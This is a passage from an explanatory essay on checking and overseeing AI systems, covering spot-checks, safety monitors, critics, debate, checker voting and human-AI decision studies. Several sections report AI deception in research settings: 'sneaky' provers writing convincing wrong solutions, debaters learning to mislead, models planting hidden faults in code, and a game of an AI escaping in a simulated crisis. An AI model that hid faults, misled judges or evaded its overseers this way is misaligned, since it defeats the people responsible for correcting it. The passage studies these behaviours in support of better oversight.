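Ergün and colleagues instead pick a random entry and search for it as if the list were in order. They compare it with the middle entry, decide which half it should be in, and repeat the process on that half. In the list with its halves swapped, this search fails for every number up to 500,000. The entries that the search can find are always in the right order relative to one another. If more than 1% of the entries would have to move to put the list in order, each search therefore has more than a 1% chance of failing, and 300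 searches would expose the problem about 95% of the time. Those searches take about 6,000 comparisons, whereas sorting the list takes about 20 million.

A second test looks up random entries from the original list, in case the program has lost some. These tests are fast but give a weaker guarantee, since a list with one entry out of place would usually pass.

### Questioning an untrusted expert

The program couldn't have prepared for the matrix checker's random list. Interactive proofs extend this idea to a whole conversation, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that may be lying.

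Suppose a wine expert claims that two bottles contain different wines, and a customer who can't taste any difference wants to test this. Out of her sight, he tosses a coin to decide which bottle to pour from, then asks her which it was. He repeats this 20 times. If she can tell the wines apart, she will be right every time. If the wines are the same, she can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time, so her chance of getting all 20 right is less than one in a million.

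The same test works on a hard math problem. Two maps each show 1,000 towns joined by roads, and the prover claims that they are different networks, not one network with the towns renamed. The verifier can't try every way of matching up the towns because there are far too many. Instead, it secretly picks one map at random, shuffles the names, and asks the prover which map it was. The prover can answer reliably only if the networks differ. As with the claim that a number has no factors, the prover has nothing simple to show that no matching exists, but random questions can still test some claims of this kind.

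The coin toss has to stay secret, because an expert who saw it would pass the test even if both glasses held the same wine. A check adds little if the decision-maker can predict it. Random questions are a way to prevent that, since even the customer doesn't know the next question until he tosses the coin.

Complexity theorists have proved that conversations of this kind can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take the computer longer than the age of the universe. But the prover may have to do an enormous amount of work, and the question must have an exact mathematical form. No such method exists for deciding whether a water plan is good.

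### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Engineers of safety-critical systems use simple checkers in a related way. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK has two systems that can each shut down its reactor alone. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code contained no mistakes. The secondary one does much less and doesn't need software to operate.

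Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, ask how reliable such a pair is. They call the simple system perfect if it will never fail in operation because of a fault in its design. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

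With values of 0.001 and 0.01, the pair fails at most 0.00001 of the time, or once in 100,000 emergencies.

The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The chance that the pair fails is then at most the chance that both conditions hold. Learning that the simple system has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that the complex one will fail in this emergency, so we can multiply the two probabilities.

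This avoids the covariance between the two systems' failures, which arises because some cases are hard for both. A hard case can make a failure more likely, but it can't affect whether the simple system is imperfect, which was settled when the engineers built it.

A 99% chance that the simple system is perfect is therefore much more valuable than 99% reliability. If we knew only that the simple system failed in 1% of emergencies, those might include every emergency in which the complex system failed. The pair would then fail once in 1,000 emergencies, as often as the complex system alone.

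The figure of 0.00001 is an average over systems that we can't tell apart. If 99 of 100 power stations had a perfect simple system, those systems would never fail, but the imperfect one at the other station might fail once in 1,000 emergencies. Someone who lives near one of the stations wouldn't know which kind it has.

### What the guarantee assumes

The two systems could still fail together if they shared a sensor or if the engineers had misunderstood when the reactor needs to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that such a common fault exists, and they assume that both systems then always fail. The bound becomes

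C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to about 0.00002. C also limits how far better engineering can lower the bound. If p_A and p_B both fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over one in 100,000.

Someone also has to estimate the chance that the simple system is imperfect. The strongest evidence of perfection is a computer-checked proof that the system meets its specification, along with tests that reveal no failures, since a single failure would disprove perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider estimates between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, though they note that nobody has experience making them.

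A simple monitor could check an AI agent in the same way if the property it enforces is also simple. Engineers might be able to prove that a monitor blocks every command that deletes files from a shared server. They couldn't prove that a monitor makes the agent do what the user wants, because nobody can define that precisely enough for a proof.

### What a monitor's false alarms cost

A simple monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the main system fails once every 1,000 hours on average, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor can miss failures. On average, the monitor then prevents at least 99% of failures, or about one every 1,010 hours. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the monitor has a flaw that makes it raise a false alarm every 1,000 hours. That averages one false alarm every 100,000 hours, so the monitor is worth having unless a false alarm does at least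 about 99 times as much harm as a failure.

If the main system fails only once in 10 million hours, the same monitor is worth having only if a false alarm does less than about 1% as much harm as a failure.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an accident in which a false alarm made an emergency worse. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the cockpit displays for a while. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification wouldn't have prevented the failure.

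Efforts to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One computer monitored the fuel level independently, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarms unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

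### Critics that point to the error

Most work that people want from AI systems has no exact test like the one for matrices, but a second AI can make the work easier to check by pointing out where the problem is. Leike gives the example of a language model that writes a large program. A person would struggle to find the bugs but could easily confirm one if another model identified the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug.

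The independent 80% checker objects to 40 of the decision-maker's 50 errors and 190 of its 950 correct answers. Suppose the answers are programs, and the checker has to support each objection with an input that should make the program fail. Someone runs the programs on all 230 inputs, dismisses the false alarms and has the 40 real errors fixed. The error rate falls from 5% to 1%, even though no one involved is as good a programmer as the decision-maker. This assumes that the checker can find such an input for each real error it objects to, and that the person knows the correct output for each input.

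The other 10 errors remain, because no one objected to them. When a critic finds no errors, that is reassuring only if we know what share of errors it usually catches. Leike proposes measuring how much critics help by planting subtle errors in some answers and testing whether people find more of them with a critic than without. He and his colleagues had tried this with summaries, and people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model, though he described the effect as fairly subtle.

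A critic may also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with solutions in which experts had located the errors. On graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. GPT-4o told flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as some stronger models did, but it was worse at saying what was wrong.

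The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about computer programs by faulty reasoning. The best model identified the actual problem in 40% of these. The human experts scored only 26%, so they may not have agreed on what counted as the problem. Another model decided whether each description matched the experts', which may have affected all these figures.

### Letting two AIs argue

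In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may not have to find them alone.

When the rules are exact, as in arithmetic, a judge can settle a disagreement by checking a small part of the work. Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to look up only one. Each AI states a subtotal for the first 512 invoices and another for the rest, and the judge checks that each pair adds up to that AI's total. Since the totals differ, the AIs must disagree about at least one of the halves, so they split that half and repeat the process. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge looks it up. If one of the AIs has told the truth throughout, the judge will side with it.

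Few arguments can be split up this neatly. The method also works only when the two AIs disagree. If both misread an invoice in the same way, they give the same total and the judge has nothing to decide. Models often make the same mistakes, so debates between similar models would leave many errors unchallenged.

Kenton et al. and Khan et al. tested debate between language models in 2024. According to Recchia et al.'s summary, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. With the same judge, accuracy also rose as the debaters became more capable. This suggests that a weak judge can benefit from stronger debaters.

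But it is easy to improve on an adviser told to argue for a wrong answer. Our decision-maker is right 95% of the time when it gives its own answer, so debate would reduce its error rate only if the judge's final decisions were right more than 95% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also warn that the benefit may disappear on harder questions, where the debaters may rely on rules of thumb they can't fully explain. Judges might then find honest arguments harder to follow, or debaters might find that dishonest arguments win more often. Either would lower the judges' accuracy, but the second would also teach the debaters to mislead. To tell which is happening, researchers need questions where they already know the real flaws.

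Another approach trains the stronger model to be easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, a capable model learns to write solutions that a smaller one can verify. Kirchner and colleagues used such a game in 2024, and also trained a "sneaky" prover to write convincing wrong solutions. Without a sneaky prover, the capable model could learn to be persuasive instead of clear.

### How success falls as the gap grows

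Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the opponent is rated d points above the overseer, the overseer's chance of winning is

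1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent, 24% if the opponent is rated 200 points higher, and 9% if 400 points higher.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers. The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general score is 400 points lower than its opponent's.

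| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger opponents. Debate does best because greater capability improved judges' decisions but didn't help debaters beat the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were no better at hiding their faults, but they more often planted one that worked.

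These percentages are estimates for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Leike had described a similar chain, in which people evaluate harder tasks with the help of an AI they have already checked on easier ones. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps creates more chances to fail, but it also narrows the gap at each step. The table uses the formula to show which effect is larger, assuming a total gap of 400 points and that both roles benefit equally from general ability.

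| Number of steps | Neither role has an advantage | The overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

In the middle column, extra steps make things worse. A chain helps when the rules favour the overseer, as they do when checking is easier than solving, but even then the benefit is limited.

The games are a rough guide to real oversight. An AI that acts out an escape in a game may not be able to carry out a real one, and many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a person. Even the strongest attackers in Backdoor Code won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% presumably comes from extending the trend to stronger systems. The opponents were also trying to win, whereas an AI that makes honest mistakes doesn't hide them, so its overseer may have an easier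 task.

### Approval by k of n checkers

A weak checker can also become more useful if it votes many times. Watts and Sokol propose having n checkers vote on a model's answer (*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, 2026). If at least k approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one and the checkers vote again. The checkers can be copies of one model, because a language model's verdict on the same answer varies at random.

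In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem whose answer is 7, and then a user insisted that the answer was 5. The model then gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. Copies of the same model judged the final answers without seeing the user's objection. They approved 73% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones.

The table shows the results of applying Watts and Sokol's formulas to these rates. The cost is relative to that of releasing the first answer unchecked.

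| Approvals needed | Share of released answers that are wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checkers | 62% | 1 |
| 1 of 1 | 32% | 3 |
| 3 of 6 | 15.5% | 6 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 9 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.6% | 15 |

The system ran until it had released 1,000 answers, and 15.6% of these were wrong. The paper gives the threshold as four of six, but its predicted error rate of 15.5% and this result both match a threshold of three of six. In a second test, a customer-service chatbot revealed a secret password in 22% of its answers to a trick question. With six checkers, 3.2% of the released answers revealed it.

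Watts and Sokol prove that adding checkers can make the failure rate as low as desired if some safe answer has a higher chance of approval than every unsafe one. The checkers don't have to be accurate. Suppose they approve a safe answer 70% of the time and the most convincing unsafe one 60% of the time, and the system requires 65% approval. With 100 checkers, the safe answer passes 88% of the time and the unsafe one 18%. With 1,000 checkers, the safe answer almost always passes and the unsafe one passes less than once in 1,000 times. The failure rate falls exponentially as checkers are added, while the amount of checking grows only linearly.

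If the checkers instead approve the unsafe answer 75% of the time, no threshold helps, because the unsafe answer more easily passes any threshold that the safe answer can pass. The model must also produce a safe answer at least occasionally, or there will be no safe answer for the checkers to select.

The condition is hard to verify. Watts and Sokol estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion in the maths test would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer, but they base this on a sample of only 100 answers. If one in 10,000 of the model's answers were wrong but approved by 99% of the checkers, the sample would almost certainly contain none of them, and no number of extra checkers would bring the failure rate near one in a trillion. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can completely guarantee the condition when a model could write so many different answers.

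## Do people improve the decisions of AI systems more accurate than themselves?

Most of the hundreds of experiments on AI-assisted decisions don't show whether people improve the AI's decisions, because they only compare people who receive AI advice with people who don't. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that someone advised by a more accurate AI can do better than someone without advice by always doing what the AI recommends. To find out whether the person adds anything, researchers must also measure how well the AI does alone.

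### Comparing the pair with its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the amount that individual scores typically vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people without it, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

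The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the second figure mostly measures the effect of letting a weaker party overrule a stronger one.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. On both of these tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time. People were right about the hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. They were right about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. The people had the same reviews and photographs as the AI, so they probably contributed separate reasoning rather than new information. They had little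 to contribute on the hotel reviews, where they did only slightly better than guessing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of the AI systems did not generate text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Newer AI has not reversed the earlier result, at least in published experiments, which tend to lag behind the latest models.

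Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis measured how well the AI performed alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching for papers and extracting of results, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

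### Doctors with a language model

Randomised trials in medicine show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

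Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases in *From Tool to Teammate* to test whether a better-designed system would help. They instructed GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and discuss any differences. Of the 70 doctors, 27 could see the AI's answer from the start, and 43 answered alone before consulting the AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before consulting the AI | 75% |
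| Doctors who answered first, after consulting the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The new design helped the doctors a lot, but they still didn't outperform the AI. The differences between the AI and the two groups that used it were not statistically significant. The AI's score, which the paper's abstract gives as 90%, comes from only 30 answers, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit or loss from adding a doctor.

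The written cases gave the doctor and the AI the same history, examination findings and test results. In a clinic, the doctor would have gathered those facts by questioning and examining the patient. A doctor who notices that a patient winces when standing up has information the AI lacks, as the mother in the penicillin example did. The trial removed this advantage, so it tested whether doctors' reasoning improves on the AI's, but not whether an AI in a clinic could do without doctors.

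People may add more when forecasting events that the data doesn't cover. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a large field experiment on retail demand. Automated forecasts were the most accurate over short periods with high uncertainty, but human input improved forecasts over long periods in stable markets. That might be because planners know about a future promotion or shop closure, though an AI could use the same facts if someone gave it them.

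### How close in accuracy do they have to be?

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its answers if a statistical model combines them with the person's own. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as boat, bear and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. The researchers then combined one person's answer with one network's, each made without access to the other.

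Some photographs that most of the networks got wrong were easy for people, and some that people found hard were easy for the networks. The correlation between a person's errors and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

Their formula extends the one for the pairs who looked at striped patches to cases where errors are not independent. Let s₁ be the AI's sensitivity, s₂ the person's, and r the correlation between the random errors in their impressions. For yes/no questions, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

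√(s₁² + (s₂ − r s₁)² / (1 − r²)).

The second term under the root is the person's contribution. It is zero if s₂ equals r × s₁, because the person's impression is then statistically the same as a noisy copy of the AI's. The person contributes in the ordinary way only if the ratio of their sensitivity to the AI's is higher than the correlation between their errors and the AI's. So a person who is much less sensitive than the AI can contribute in this way only if the errors are nearly independent.

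We can apply this to our AI decision-maker, which is right 95% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time and so has 51% of the AI's sensitivity. The table also shows a person who is right 90% of the time.

| Correlation between their errors | Error rate with the 80% person | Error rate with the 90% person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.33 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.51 | 5.0% | 4.2% |

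With independent errors, the person who is 80% accurate removes more than a third of the AI's errors. At a correlation of 0.33, which Steyvers and colleagues used for people and networks in their theoretical predictions, the person removes about one in 16. At 0.51, the person removes none. At higher correlations, the formula again shows a small benefit, but only because it counts the person's "yes" as slight evidence for "no".

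Steyvers and colleagues also set a harder test, in which a person and an AI together have to do better than two people and two AIs. Adding a second AI that is also right 95% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.71 with the first AI's, would reduce the error rate from 5% to 3.8%. A person whose errors have a correlation of 0.33 with the first AI's would have to be right about 88% of the time to reduce it more than the second AI does.

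These figures assume that someone knows both sensitivities and the correlation, and weights each answer correctly. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimated such weights from data in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models each tried to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a neuroscientist improved every team of models.

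The experts and models saw the same two texts, and the models chose the one to which they assigned the higher probability. Different items were difficult for the models than for the experts, so the experts seem to have contributed separate reasoning. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding an expert no longer reliably helped.

Yáñez and colleagues chose test items and models for which the experts were only slightly less accurate than the models, because experts would have less to correct in a far better model. The result therefore shows that a slightly less accurate person can help, but not that the same person would help a current model.

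### Overruling the AI in the wrong cases

In ordinary use, nobody calculates the weights, and a person simply sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. It used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The tie-breaking was simulated from answers that people had given without advice.

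In all 10 datasets, breaking ties this way was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Advising people was less accurate because they were only slightly more likely to accept the advice when it was right than when it was wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

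On average across the datasets, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. The table applies these averages to 1,000 cases, so the AI and the person disagree in 340 of them.

| How disputes are settled | Correct AI answers kept, of 210 | Wrong AI answers corrected, of 130 | Right decisions, of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 210 | 0 | 210 |
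| The person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person decides independently | 149 | 61 | 210 |

In these disputes, the person who had seen the AI's answer rejected 80% of its wrong answers but also 66% of its correct ones, a ratio of only 1.2. The AI was right 1.6 times as often as it was wrong, so by the condition for overriding a decision-maker, the ratio had to be at least 1.6.

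The independent second person did better than that, but on average no better than accepting the AI's answer every time. Tie-breaking was more accurate than the AI alone in some datasets, but in others it only reduced the accuracy lost by involving people. It also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The same habits would do more damage with a more accurate AI. Suppose our 80% accurate person has the final say over our 95% accurate AI and responds to its answers the way people in these datasets did. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 230 of 1,000 questions. The person corrects 32 of the AI's errors but rejects 125 of its correct answers, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 14%. People might defer more to an AI with such a good record, which would reduce the damage.

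Deferring more to an AI would not make people better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. Someone who has mistaken a cancerous mole for a harmless one may reject the AI's correct answer because of that mistake. Under Christensen's Independence principle, they would instead consider how often the AI is right when they disagree with it.

Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answer, and independent tie-breaking was still clearly more accurate in 11 of them. It was less accurate in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a second person was little better than chance.

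### Accepting the answer without examining it

People can also fail by barely checking the AI's answer. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams made forecasts, some with a language model. Some participants, whom the study calls "automators", adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. Others made a guess first and used the model to check it, or went back and forth with the model.

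Automators catch almost none of the AI's errors. But if the AI is much more accurate than they are, they will still make good forecasts, and a manager who looks only at their results could conclude that the oversight is working. The testers in Anthropic's coding study, who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, may have become automators too.

Boredom and trust probably both make reviewers less careful. A reviewer of an AI that is right 95% of the time finds nothing wrong with 19 out of 20 answers. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 50 answers a day would see an error about once every four weeks. Each day without an error makes careful checking seem less worthwhile, although the next error may be as harmful as the last.

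A second check can have the same effect. Suppose a nurse who works alone catches 80% of errors in preparing drugs. If two nurses check the same drug, each may relax because the other is also looking. If each then catches only half of the errors, and they miss errors independently, together they catch 75%, less than one nurse working alone. Two nurses catch more errors than one only if each still catches more than about 55%.

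A person could put less effort into reviewing work if an AI has already reviewed it, or if they know another person will review it afterwards. Planting errors, as Ghanem proposes, would show how much their effort has dropped, if reviewers can't tell which errors are tests and the evaluator measures each check while the others are in place.

### Who should answer first?

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer may make them less likely to simply accept it, but it can also make their final answers worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who answered before consulting it. When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, its influence improves the doctor's answers. But it also makes the doctor less useful as a check, because the doctor is more likely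 to repeat the AI's mistakes.

Making the doctors answer first caused a different problem, because they pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them. When it had not received any, its answer included all three diagnoses that another doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

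The AI's second opinion therefore partly repeated the doctor's. Asking the AI to ignore the doctor's answer did not work, but withholding that answer until the AI has finished would. The doctor and the AI can then answer independently, in either order, and compare their results.

Hospitals face the same problem when one nurse checks another. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that double-checks range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation. For example, a nurse who works out a dose from the prescription can catch a colleague's arithmetic mistake. A nurse who is asked "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" may just look at the syringe and agree, which confirms that it contains five millilitres but not that five millilitres is the right dose.

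The two procedures can leave the same signatures on a form, which makes double-checking hard to evaluate. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors in giving drugs. Most of the studies in the review had not defined independent checking or measured how closely staff followed it. We therefore can't tell from the review whether independent checks fail or nurses seldom perform them.

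Staff may skip much of a double-check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a hospital simulation in which half of the participants performed at most one of the seven steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, found that medication errors were less likely to cause harm where staff had double-checked. Wards that double-check may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the checks prevented the harm. Both the audit and the systematic review could be right if double-checks mainly catch the most dangerous errors.

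A fingerprint laboratory can make its checks independent through blind verification, in which the second examiner sees the two prints but not the first examiner's conclusion. This works fully only if the laboratory also hides clues to that conclusion. If it sends only claimed matches for verification, the second examiner can infer that a colleague found a match. Similarly, a person who reviews only answers that an AI has approved can infer the AI's verdict on each one.

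Blind checking takes longer than confirming an answer, and it doesn't remove mistakes both checkers make, such as reading a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms.

### Giving people the doubtful cases

People don't have to check every decision an AI makes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested selective deference in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI that used web searches to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They measured its confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating how often it gave its most common verdict.

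The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Those sentences made up 15% of the total and accounted for almost half of the AI's errors. Using the majority verdict for them and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

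Here, less accurate people improved a more accurate AI's decisions, adding about 30 correct ones across 1,918 sentences. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on the same sentences. The gain also required more than one person per sentence, and individual people were right only 75.1% of the time on the full set.

Jain and colleagues then tested 10 ways for the AI to help the people who judged the doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

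The people saw the AI's evidence but not its conclusion, so they could use its information and still reason independently. They could also search the web and might have found a page the AI missed. The gain could therefore have come from their reasoning, new information or both.

As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and seeing the AI's conclusions made them less accurate. An organisation that tested such a system only once, with new staff, might keep using assistance that had become harmful.

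The method also can't correct errors the AI makes confidently. These were more than half of this AI's errors, so even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences correctly, accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

### Interventions in long tasks

On longer tasks, people can intervene while an AI works as well as accept or reject its answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents could often do the work, but people still redirected them along the way.

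This doesn't show that half of the tasks would have failed without help, because a researcher might have stepped in to save time, or the agent might have recovered by itself. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often interventions did harm. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and its errors would also affect the figure.

OpenAI doesn't report what people contributed when they intervened. They may have given the agent new information, such as that a colleague had found a fault in the dataset that morning. The agent would need less of this help if it could read the team's messages. People may also have caught errors by reasoning separately about files the agent had already examined, for example by noticing that an experiment's results were implausibly good. Access to more files wouldn't replace that kind of check.

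An intervention can also correct the request. A researcher who asks for a faster program may realise, on seeing the first version, that they care more about memory use. Even a more skilled agent couldn't have known this in advance, because the researcher hadn't yet thought about it. OpenAI reports that its researchers still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Interventions of this kind would continue for as long as they do, however accurate the agents became.

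To find out which kind is most common, OpenAI could record what each intervention supplied and let a random sample of low-risk tasks continue without intervention. If the agents did as well without corrections to their reasoning but worse without the facts people supplied, people would be more useful as sources of information than as reviewers.
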